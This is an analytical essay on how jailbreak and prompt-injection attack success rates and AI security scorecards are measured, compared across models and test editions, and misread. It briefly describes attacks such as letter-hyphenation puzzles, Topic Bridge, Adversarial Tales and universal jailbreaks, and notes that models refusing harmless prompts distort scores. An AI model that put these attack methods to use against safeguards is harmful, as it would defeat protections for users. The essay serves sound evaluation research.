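### Prompts that are not harmful

An ASR is supposed to show how often a model does something it shouldn't, so every seed prompt has to ask for something the model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to break large AI providers' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, these prompts "succeeded" 31 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52 percent on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, the rate was between 80 and 94 percent.

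Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that a model could answer without breaking any policy, so the results may not mean that the models were very unsafe. In the adult-content category, one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult website subscriptions work.

They then examined the ten prompts on political activities. Chu and colleagues had stressed that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such activities. The policy probably in force at the time banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Compliance would clearly have broken this policy for only one of the ten prompts, a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3 refused that prompt in the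 sample responses that Chu and colleagues published. Of the other prompts, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

Many of the ten prompts begin with "Can you", so a model might say that it can help and ask for details. Another prompt asked for "persuasive scripts" for calling constituents, and Llama 3 wrote a bland template in which the candidate gives a name and asks what is on the voter's mind. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would count both kinds of response.

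The experiment with repeated plain requests used the same 160 prompts, so some of its 83 percent must come from questions Llama 2 had no reason to refuse.

Harmless prompts in a test set raise the attack success rate (ASR) more for models that answer reasonable questions than for models that refuse them. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are harmless. Model X answers all 30 and complies with 7 of the 70 harmful ones, while model Y answers 10 of the harmless prompts and complies with 14 of the harmful ones. X's ASR is 37 percent and Y's is 24 percent, so Y looks safer even though it complied with twice as many harmful requests.

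D'Angelo suggests first running the prompts without any attack. If many already succeed, he says, the test is measuring bad labels or a poorly matched rubric. This check is easy to run, but a high baseline could also come from a model with weak safeguards, so someone still has to check the prompts against the policy.

A similar problem affects comparisons between categories for one model. If a scorecard reports an ASR of 40 percent for fraud and 10 percent for hate speech, the fraud prompts may have been easier to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If both sets of prompts were representative samples of what real users ask, the two rates would show which kind of harmful request the model complies with more often in practice. Comparing two models on the same fraud prompts avoids unequal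 difficulty, provided the prompts really ask for help with fraud.

### The settings that have to match

Even when two tests use the same goals, attacks and counting rule, each ASR applies only to the target and settings tested. The model version is the first thing to check, since a small change in version number can come with a large change in behavior. In the tests described earlier, for instance, one kind of persuasive message succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 about 18 times as often as against Fable 5.

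The system prompt can affect test results as much as the model does. SPLX's security score for GPT-5 rose from about 2 to 43 when SPLX added a basic system prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says that changes to the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, largely fixed some safety problems Anthropic had found. A business building on the same model would not automatically get that fix, and a tester who used the model without that prompt would not measure its effect.

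Reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers) affects safety in ways that are hard to predict. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), more effort made gpt-oss-20b safer when the parts of a harmful request were scattered through a long text. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), thinking made two other models less safe. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses fell from 75.6 percent without thinking to 52.0 percent with it, and Pangu-Embedded-7B's fell from 99.8 to 75.0 percent.

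The effect of thinking can change direction within one model. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8's ASR with thinking fell from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in a browser. No general correction can therefore make a result with thinking comparable to one without it. With thinking on, Mythos 5 had a browser ASR of 29.7 percent, slightly better than Opus 4.8's 31.5 percent. Comparing Mythos 5's result with the 17.8 percent that Opus 4.8 had without thinking would make Opus 4.8 look much safer.

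Temperature deserves special attention in best-of-*K* tests, since it can raise the chance of an occasional success while leaving the one-shot rate almost unchanged.

Filters that check a model's inputs or outputs can affect attack success rates more than the choice of model does. Anthropic ran its browser test with and without "auto mode", which looks for malicious text in what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking on for both. With them, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Sonnet 5. The first comparison is useful to a company that will build its own safeguards, and the second to someone who will use Anthropic's product with auto mode on. Comparing one developer's filtered product with another's unfiltered model would not help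 either of them.

Testers don't always know whether a filter is present. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports success rates of 14 percent against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 23 percent with low reasoning. Most of the inputs produced an error instead of an answer, so the team suspected a filter outside the model. Whether testers count such errors as failed attacks or exclude them can change the success rate considerably. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 attacks and 8 of the other 40 succeed, the rate is 8 percent with the blocked attacks included and 20 percent without them.

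Identical settings may not exist for models from different developers. Each company defines "high" reasoning effort for itself, and a tester can't install one developer's filters on another's service. The tester can still apply one rule to every model, such as using each model's default customer settings, and report that rule with the results.

Developers don't follow a common rule for reporting attack success rates. VentureBeat (2026) found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use and gave some results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

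Two tests ranked OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's system card, attackers broke Sol 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, Terra 30.4 percent and Luna 43.9 percent. In OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, average attack success rates were 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rates in OpenAI's test differ by less than a percentage point, so their order may mean little. Both sets of figures could also be correct, since the tests used different attacks.

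### How far the argument reaches

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two-part condition as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but rates that estimate different quantities can still support a conclusion if one sets a limit on the other. In Anthropic's system card, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt. Extra attempts can't lower a best-of-*K* rate, so Opus 5's one-attempt rate is at most 2.0 percent (the card gives it as 0.2 percent) and must be lower than Sol's on this benchmark. If Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts had been above 3.1 percent, the two numbers would not have shown which model was easier to break with a single attempt.

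An identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, though both versions should use the same definition of toxic speech. Two versions of a model can have incomparable scores on the same test if the developer trained the second version on the test's contents. So a publisher's assurance that it treated every model alike doesn't show that the comparison is fair.

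The argument also doesn't apply to red-teaming that is meant only to find flaws. A team that wants to know whether its chatbot can leak customer data needs only one working attack, and it can change its methods after every attempt.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and looked for remedies, such as He and colleagues' equal query budgets. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a separate critique of the whole testing process, also gives practical reasons for the shortcomings it describes. The expense of adaptive attacks, for example, limited one study described earlier to 40 cases.

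Promptfoo, whose software produces ASRs, agrees with much of the criticism. D'Angelo writes that the choice of attempts, success criteria and prompts can change a reported ASR by 50 percentage points or more even when the attack is the same. He cites no study for this figure, but it is plausible. In his worked example, an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has an ASR of 39.5 percent with 50 attempts and 98 percent with 392. In the multi-turn tests described earlier, changing only the judge moved one model's ASR by 57 points.

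D'Angelo lists nine questions that a paper should answer about its ASR, including how many attempts it allowed, which judge it used and what the rate was without a jailbreak. If the answers are missing, he advises readers to treat the number as "directional, not comparable." Even the direction may be wrong when a reader wants to know which of two models is safer. The ranking of models A and B reverses at the sixth attempt, so the reader can't rely on it without knowing the number of attempts.

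## What happens to a comparison when the test set changes?

When a publisher replaces its attacks between editions, scores with the same name and scale come from different tests. F5 does this every month for its security index, CASI. If a model's score changes, the cause may be the model, the test or both. F5's lists, which go back to February 2025, show how hard it is to tell these causes apart.

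### The jump in August 2026

In July 2026, Grok 4.3 had a CASI of 16.25, the lowest of the latest flagship models in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026). A month later, F5 Labs (2026) gave the same model 70.28. Other models also rose:

| Model | July | August | Distance from 100, July | Distance from 100, August | August distance as a share of July's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 83.75 | 29.72 | 35% |
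| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | 53.42 | 25.35 | 47% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 83.68 | 94.65 | 16.32 | 5.35 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 6.92 | 2.38 | 34% |

The distance from a perfect score shrank to about a third of its earlier size for three of the models and to about half for GLM-5.2, even though Grok gained about twelve times as many points as Sonnet. Four more models were in the top ten in both months. Their distances shrank to 35 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano), 36 percent (Qwen3.5-397B) and 44 percent (GPT-5.4 Mini). Six of the eight models fall between 33 and 36 percent, and those six come from five different companies. A change in how F5 measures is a much more likely explanation than five companies reducing their models' weaknesses by about the same proportion in the same month.

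Of the eight models, only GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-397B swapped places. A change to the test set can therefore leave the ranking almost the same even when it makes the scores useless for comparing one edition with the next.

Comparing scores from different months' tests can be misleading. Grok 4.5 entered the list in August with 45.20, the lowest score that month and 25 points below its predecessor, Grok 4.3, on the same test. Setting it against Grok 4.3's July score of 16.25 would wrongly suggest a great improvement. F5 Labs wrote in August that security gaps were static while open models caught up in ability. Yet the gap between Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and GLM-5.2, an open one, had just halved from 46.5 points to 23, probably because the whole scale had shifted. The change is therefore poor evidence for either a narrowing gap or a static one.

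The August rise also reversed an earlier fall. Four models were in the top ten every month from May to August:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

The first three ended within a point of where they had started. A chart description in F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026) notes that all models declined in June, but the notes beside that month's list describe the fall company by company. According to those notes, the Qwen family had the steepest decline, and OpenAI's smaller models "gave back much of their standing". Someone who chose a model in June because of them would have been reacting to a dip that disappeared two months later.

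### Possible explanations for the jump

F5 has said that its monthly articles explain notable score movements, but neither the July nor the August article explains this one. A change to the attacks or the scoring formula might explain it. In the original methodology, CalypsoAI, which created the index, called its leaderboard a "living artefact" and said that new versions would reflect updates to the attack database and to the security score itself. CalypsoAI also asked readers to note the version number whenever they cited a score.

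The August pattern could appear if F5 added many attacks that most models resist or removed many that used to succeed. A different judge could have a similar effect if it failed to flag successful attacks that the old one flagged.

A new formula that shrank every distance in proportion, for example by reducing the penalty for each failure, could be only part of the explanation. If F5 had multiplied every distance by 0.35, even a model with a score of 0 would have moved up to 65, but Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 in August. Either the new formula affected some models differently or F5 changed more than the formula.

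Model settings are another possible explanation. In June, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 and the version without reasoning scored 51.95, so a switch between the two kinds of version could account for much of Grok 4.3's rise. To explain the general pattern, F5 would have had to change the settings of many models at once. There are some signs that F5 doesn't always test or describe the same configuration. Between June and July, the ability score F5 Labs listed for GPT-5.5 rose from 38.4 to 50.4 percent, its cost figure nearly tripled, and its CASI rose by 13 points, which F5 Labs called the month's most dramatic improvement. F5 may have tested the same model with more reasoning, or it may only have corrected the ability and cost figures.

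Finally, the models themselves may have changed. F5's *The authority trap* (2026), an August 13 post covering the previous four months of research, favors this explanation for swings in general. It points out that developers can update system prompts, classifiers and other safeguards without renaming a model, but it doesn't mention new attacks as a possible cause. Developers do make such updates, but they can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Nemotron-3 Ultra and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unless F5 used a hosted copy whose operator had changed something, it tested the same two models in July and August.

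The same post gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 80 in one paragraph and 58 in the next. The 80 is from May, and the 58 appears alongside a July result. F5 uses the 80 to show how much a model's size matters and the 58 to show how far a model's CASI score can differ from its agentic score, the ARS. F5 doesn't comment on the 22-point difference.

The ARS scores are also evidence against a sudden improvement in the models. Three of the models whose CASI rose in August were in the ARS top ten in both months. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 4 points on the ARS, while GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini changed by less than one point. The two indexes test different things, but if the models had improved, they would probably have gained at least a little on both.

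The evidence suggests that the measurement changed, but it doesn't show which part. Publishing the results for each attack would do much to settle the question. CalypsoAI handled a similar break better in May 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability score fell from 84.50 to 44.44 percent. The company announced in the same edition that it had replaced the benchmarks used for that column, so readers had no reason to think the model had become half as capable.

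### Trends that depend on which models are in the average

CalypsoAI's 2025 notes interpreted several changes in the average score as changes in developers' priorities. One way to check these readings is to look only at models that were on the published list in both months:

| 2025 edition | Reported change in the average | CalypsoAI's explanation | Models on both lists | Their average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
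| May | about −6% | Developers favor performance over security | 7 | +0.2 points |
| June | about +7% | Developers may be putting more emphasis on security | 7 | −0.2 points |
| August | −12.5% | AI agents wrote the new attacks | 8 | −3.5 points |

In May, the seven models that stayed on the list did about as well as before. The reported average probably fell because CalypsoAI had added many new models that month, several of which scored in the low fifties. Models outside the top ten may also have declined. Either way, the falling average is weak evidence that developers were neglecting security. Better evidence from the same edition is that three newer models scored lower than older ones from the same families on that month's test: Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88 against 94 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 scored 51 against 67 for GPT-4o, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 52 against 65 for an older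 Llama model. New attacks can't explain these differences unless they happened to suit the older models. CalypsoAI was therefore right to warn about retesting before upgrading, although its claim about the trend was unsound.

June's "welcome reversal" came from a change in which models were listed. The average of the ten published scores rose from 71.9 to 76.9, almost exactly the reported 7 percent. All of that rise came from replacing three models that had scored between 52 and 57 with three others, including Claude 4 Sonnet at 95.12. CalypsoAI acknowledged a month later that Claude 4 Sonnet's release had skewed the scores and kept them from dropping. It then said that a new attack was causing drops in all models, although the scores of five of the ten models on the July list had gone up.

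CalypsoAI attributed August's 12.5 percent fall to its new attacks, which is partly right. Three downloadable models lost between 5.8 and 6.8 points. Their files had not changed, so the test had most likely become harder for them. But the eight models on both lists lost only 4.5 percent on average, and CalypsoAI had also just added some of its lowest scorers ever, including Grok 4 at 3.32 and three Mistral models that averaged 13.36. It is unclear how much of the 12.5 percent came from the attacks and how much from the added models. In September, the agents wrote another set of attacks, and one of the downloadable models, a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, regained 4.9 of the 5.8 points it had lost.

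More recent interpretations have the same difficulty. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) argues that leading models are stable while challengers are volatile. Between April and May 2026, MiniMax M2.5 lost 29.35 points and the non-reasoning Grok 4.20 lost 20.97. F5 Labs had also added an attack called BiasJailbreak, which repeats a harmful request with different demographic groups and checks whether the model responds consistently. Six models listed in both months moved by less than 3 points, so the test had not become much harder for everyone. Either the two challengers changed or the new attacks hit their particular weaknesses. Scores for each attack would help to show which explanation is right.

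The leaders' scores look stable partly because they are near the top of the scale. If every model's distance from 100 shrinks to 35 percent of its original size, a model at 98 gains 1.3 points and a model at 40 gains 39. The leader looks steady even though both distances shrank by the same proportion. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of F5 Labs' examples of stability, stayed within a 1.62-point range from February to May but dropped 4.69 points in June.

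F5 Labs (2025) has also tried to explain a company's position by events outside the test. In November 2025, it credited Anthropic's lead to its training method, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and linked GPT-5's decline to newly disclosed flaws in ChatGPT. But CASI tests models, and those flaws were in the product built around them. F5 Labs had also added a new attack that month, and it noted that GPT-5 was vulnerable to that month's attacks. That vulnerability is a more direct explanation, since the attacks were part of the test.

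### Why publishers renew their attacks

Using the same attacks every month would make the scores comparable, but a fixed test loses its value once its contents leak. Many attacks come from public papers, which developers read and which may end up in training data. Private prompts also become less private with use, because testing a hosted model sends them to the developer's servers. A rising score on an old test may therefore reflect the developer's familiarity with the attacks.

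Developers can block a known attack quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers demonstrated a technique that got Claude Fable 5 to write code for exploiting a software flaw, and a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model for 18 days. When the model returned, a retrained classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A test built around that technique would then have shown a near-perfect defense, but a buyer would have learned little from it about how well the model would resist the next technique.

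Renewing a test set can also reveal weaknesses that the old one couldn't detect. Before BiasJailbreak, CASI had mainly tested whether a model refused plainly worded harmful requests. A model could do very well on that test and still refuse a request in one demographic framing but answer it in another.

Each attack added to the test set changes what the score measures. Topic Bridge, which F5 added in June 2026, is a prompt injection that uses a made-up conversation to lead from the current topic to the attacker's instruction. Adversarial Tales, which F5 added in July, is a jailbreak that asks for a literary analysis of a story with a harmful procedure in its plot. A model might resist one well and the other poorly.

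Readers can't judge how much harder the test has become just from knowing which attack is new. Adversarial Tales succeeded 71.3 percent of the time on average against 26 models in the research F5 Labs cites, and 91 percent of the time against the Qwen family. Yet Qwen3.5-397B's CASI rose by 3.55 points in the month F5 added the attack. The attack may have little effect on the score among thousands of prompts, or other changes may have outweighed it.

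### One list can mix several rounds

Renewing a test only helps a ranking if the publisher also retests the old models. F5 seems not to have always done this for its ARS lists. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ARS of 87.34 in every edition from July 2025 to June 2026. The attacking agents adapt during a test, so fresh tests would be very unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places twelve times. F5 probably carried the old score forward. The June 2026 list included it alongside a new score of 93.50 for Claude Opus 4.8.

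In February 2026, F5 Labs (2026) announced that a new attack contributed to both CASI and ARS scores, but all ten ARS scores on that month's list were identical to January's. Models added later may have faced the new attack while older ones kept their earlier scores. The February CASI list can't confirm this because its ten rows are copies of the April list, apparently by mistake.

### Tables built from separate sources

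A table compiled from several organizations' reports has the same problem in a more severe form, since the test can change from one column to the next. VentureBeat published such a table to compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with several OpenAI models. One row is labeled "Prompt injection defense":

| Model | Entry | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% prevention, or 99.4% with added safeguards | Attacks stopped in Anthropic's tests of tool use |
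| GPT-5 | About 20% attack success | Injections that worked in an outside assessment by Fujitsu |
| o3 and o4-mini | 0.86 | How well the models follow system-level instructions that conflict with a developer's |
| o1 | Higher attack success than GPT-4o | A comparison with another OpenAI model, without a number |

The same model could produce both figures if the tests used different mixes of attacks. Suppose a model falls for 1 percent of well-known injections and 40 percent of new ones. On a test with 92 percent well-known attacks, it would prevent about 96 percent, so about 4 percent would succeed. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, about 20 percent would succeed. Converting the first entry into a 4 percent success rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was five times as vulnerable.

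The 0.86 can't be converted at all. It measures what a model does when two legitimate sources of instructions disagree, whereas a prompt injection comes from a source with no legitimate authority. A model could always rank system instructions above a developer's and still obey every command hidden in a web page.

Although VentureBeat acknowledged that the metrics and attack methods differed, it wrote that the gap suggested Anthropic had hardened its model against hostile text in tool outputs. Anthropic's own result may support that conclusion, but the gap provides no further evidence for it.

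Another row, for one-attempt success rates in coding, has a similar problem. It lists 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 5 percent for o1. VentureBeat attributes the 89 percent to testing by SPLX and another security company, NeuralTrust. That figure may come from subtracting SPLX's overall score of 11 from 100, the misreading described earlier. If so, it is neither a coding result nor a success rate. The o1 figure covers requests for malicious code, where the user is the attacker.

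VentureBeat's article contains a better comparison that is missing from the table. On one benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9 percent against GPT-5.1. The table presents the same 4.7 percent as a coding result. A buyer can learn more from these three results on a shared test than from a full row of figures from different tests.

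### Linking test rounds with anchors

Publishers can change their attacks and still compare rounds if they keep an anchor, which is a test item or model that stays the same from one round to the next. Exam boards use anchor questions for this purpose when they replace most of an exam each year.

Suppose a publisher tests an unchanged model, P, in both rounds. P scores 60 in the first and 75 in the second, which suggests that the second test is 15 points easier. A new model that scores 80 in the second round would then have scored about 65 in the first. An old model that scored 70 in the first round was therefore more secure, even though its published score is lower.

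This assumes that the easier test would have raised every model's score by 15 points. Suppose the publisher had used another unchanged model, Q, whose score rose from 60 to 65. The second test would seem only 5 points easier, so the new model's score would be adjusted from 80 to 75, and the new model would beat the old one. With only one anchor, the choice of anchor can decide which model wins, and readers can't tell this from the result.

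CalypsoAI's early lists show that this can happen in practice. In February 2025, two downloadable models had nearly equal scores. By April, they were more than 20 points apart:

| Model | February 2025 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.42 | 71.46 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.79 | 50.86 | −23.93 |
| GPT-4o | 75.06 | 68.65 | −6.41 |

With the DeepSeek model as the anchor, the test became about 3 points harder, which implies that GPT-4o got about 3.5 points worse. If Llama is the anchor instead, the test became about 24 points harder and GPT-4o improved by about 17.5 points. The two anchors lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-4o, even though both were fixed files of the same size and the DeepSeek model was itself built from a Llama model.

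Adding or subtracting points also fails near the top of the scale. Nemotron-3 Ultra gained 10.97 points in August 2026, and adding that to Claude Sonnet 5's July score gives 104. Scaling the distances from 100 works better:

predicted distance = old distance × (anchor's new distance / anchor's old distance)

With Nemotron as the anchor, the better formula predicts August scores of 97.7 for Sonnet 5 (actual 97.62) and 72.5 for Grok 4.3 (actual 70.28). For GLM-5.2 it predicts 82.5, almost 8 points above the actual 74.65. So even this formula can be far off for a particular model, either because the model handles the new attacks less well or because someone ran it differently.

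A publisher should therefore use several anchor models, spread across the scale and from different developers. If their scores all shift similarly, the link is fairly safe. Differences between the shifts roughly indicate how uncertain the link is. Downloadable models make better anchors than hosted ones, which can change or disappear. While CalypsoAI was preparing its April 2025 edition, Google appeared to withdraw Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had just entered the top ten. A model that scores 98 every month is also a poor anchor because its score can barely rise if the test becomes easier.

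Anchor items, the attacks kept the same from one test set to the next, make it easier to separate changes in the test from changes in the model. Suppose a fifth of the attacks are anchors, and a model's overall attack success rate rises from 20 percent to 36 percent. If the anchors still succeed 20 percent of the time and the new attacks succeed 40 percent of the time, the model probably hasn't changed and the new attacks are harder to resist (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36). If the anchors' success rate has also risen to 36 percent, the model or its settings have probably changed.

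The old items can leak, and developers of hosted models receive them again in every round. A model that has learned them will score better on them than its real resistance to attack warrants. The publisher would then conclude that the model had improved and that the new attacks were unusually hard. One warning sign is a gap between scores on old and new items that keeps growing for one developer's models but not for downloadable models released before the test began. To limit the damage, a publisher can retire some old items each round and replace them with items from the previous round, so that neighboring rounds always overlap but no item stays in use for long.

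## Do different scorecards agree about the same models?

Two security scorecards ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in opposite orders within seven weeks of GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025. SPLX published its results a day after the release and scored GPT-5 below GPT-4o with every system prompt it tried. In September, CalypsoAI scored GPT-5 more than 14 points above GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
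|---|---|---|
| SPLX, no system prompt | 11 | 29 |
| SPLX, basic system prompt | 57 | 81 |
| SPLX, hardened system prompt | 55 | 97 |
| CalypsoAI's security index (CASI) | 82.34 | 67.95 |

CalypsoAI called the GPT-5 models "a massive security improvement over the GPT-4 family," but SPLX called GPT-5 without a system prompt "nearly unusable for enterprise." CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team, like CalypsoAI, rated GPT-5 well, finding that it had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. SPLX's co-founder, Ante Gojsalic, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably used very specific tests with little relevance to industry. OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. Another security company, NeuralTrust, also jailbroke GPT-5 that week, but one working attack doesn't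 show whether GPT-4o was any better.

### What could explain the reversal

The gaps of 18, 24 and 42 points between the two models are unlikely to be due to chance. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in each condition, and with that many, chance would rarely move a simple pass rate by more than about 3 points.

Differences in what the two companies measured can't fully explain the disagreement. SPLX's overall score also includes made-up facts and staying on topic, while CASI covers only jailbreaks and prompt injections. But GPT-5 trailed in SPLX's security category too, by 80 points with no system prompt, 9 with the basic one and 39 with the hardened one. The 9-point gap might be due to chance if only about a quarter of the scenarios were security attacks.

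Differences in system prompts don't explain the disagreement either. CASI tests the model itself, so the closest match among SPLX's tests should be the one without a system prompt, but that test showed the largest gap in GPT-4o's favor. Oddly, adding basic safety instructions raised GPT-5's SPLX security score from 2 to 43 but lowered GPT-4o's from 82 to 52. One possible reason is that a system prompt gives attackers something new to steal or override, in which case the security scores with and without one come partly from different tests.

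The judge could have caused some of the reversal. SPLX notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which offer acceptable help instead of a flat refusal. A judge that looks for refusals would mark many of these harmless answers as successful attacks, which could make the better model look worse. Earlier judges misread Claude 2.1's safe responses in a similar way. This is a conjecture, because SPLX's post doesn't describe its judge. It also can't easily explain a security score as low as 2, because GPT-5 would have had to give almost no plain refusals.

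The two companies may also have tested different versions of GPT-5. GPT-5 can switch between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, and neither company reported which one it tested or at what setting. F5 Labs now hosts CalypsoAI's old lists, and its September agentic table gives GPT-5 an ability score and a cost that fit GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The error may be confined to those two columns, but it shows that GPT-5 models were easy to mix up. OpenAI also told CyberScoop that it was continually improving its safeguards, so CalypsoAI may have tested a better-protected GPT-5 several weeks later.

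The remaining difference is in the attacks and how the companies weighted them. SPLX highlighted an attack that puts hyphens between all the letters of a request and presents it as a decryption puzzle. CalypsoAI's new attack that month replaced letters with look-alikes. Both disguise the request, and neither gives an obvious reason to expect opposite rankings. CalypsoAI's own agentic test is more informative. In November 2025, F5 Labs listed GPT-5 at 81.88 and GPT-4o at 79.48 on that test, a lead of less than 3 points, compared with 14 points on the company's other score. The kind of attack clearly mattered, but the published figures aren't enough to separate its effect on the reversal from the effects of the judge and the settings. Having the same judge score both companies' stored responses would have helped separate them.

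### FAR.AI and F5 in the summer of 2026

The two best-matched scorecards of 2026, from FAR.AI and F5 Labs, agree much more closely. FAR.AI tested seven models in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13. It counted universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain such as explosives. F5 Labs scored five of the seven models in July or August. The table combines Timm and colleagues' jailbreak counts with F5 Labs' scores. A dash means that F5 Labs' lists and notes for that month give no score for the model.

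| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | CASI, July | CASI, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 98.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 89.67 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 78.47 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | Fewer than 63 | At least 10 | 16.25 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | – | 45.20 |

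By FAR.AI's main measure, a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5, about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77 percent were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and none were for the Claude and GPT models. When FAR.AI sent the chemical and explosives requests without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of them, so the gap in those domains came from how the models handled attacks.

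In August, F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. It also scored Grok 4.5 below Grok 4.3, and FAR.AI likewise found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 under random search. The exception was biology, where experts found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In July, F5 scored Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 far above Grok 4.3, as FAR.AI's results would suggest.

The models that F5 Labs and FAR.AI tested match fairly well, but not exactly. Both organizations tested Fable 5 after July 1, when Anthropic brought it back with a new safety classifier. According to F5 Labs, that classifier sends suspicious requests about software flaws to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6, FAR.AI tested Sol, while F5 Labs lists Terra and Luna. In Anthropic's tests, attackers broke Terra about one and a half times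 as often as Sol.

Settings are harder to match because F5 doesn't list them. Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning, but ran Gemini and Grok at high. They believe that more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the lower setting put Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage. But the evidence on the effect of reasoning is mixed, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

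The date of a scorecard also matters. By late November, F5 Labs ranked Grok 4.7, at its high setting, third, with 93.31 points. A buyer who had concluded from the summer's results that "Grok is insecure" would have been out of date within months, at least by F5's measure. Readers can also wrongly assume continuity from a model's name. In October 2025, F5 Labs gave a model called Grok 4 a score of 76.06, two months after CalypsoAI had given it 3.32, the lowest score in the index's history at the time. If one publisher's scores for the same name can differ this much, another publisher's result can't match both.

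### Counting the pairs in the same order

A simple way to measure agreement between two tests is to count how often they rank the same model higher, across all pairs of models that appear in both. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' test of browser agents, described earlier, using its results under adaptive attack.

| Tests compared | Models on both | Pairs that both tests separate | Pairs in the same order |
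|---|---|---|---|
| SPLX and CalypsoAI, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |
| FAR.AI and F5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 | 2 | 2 |
| FAR.AI and F5, August 2026 | Fable 5, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues and F5, July 2026 | Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues and FAR.AI | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order, compared with an average of five by chance. FAR.AI and F5 agree on all five pairs they share. If their tests had nothing in common, Grok 4.3 would come last of three in July one time in three, and F5 would match FAR.AI's August order one time in six, so both would happen about one time in 18. This agreement is encouraging, but four of the five pairs compare a Claude or GPT model with a Grok model, so they are closer to one finding about three developers than to four separate findings about models.

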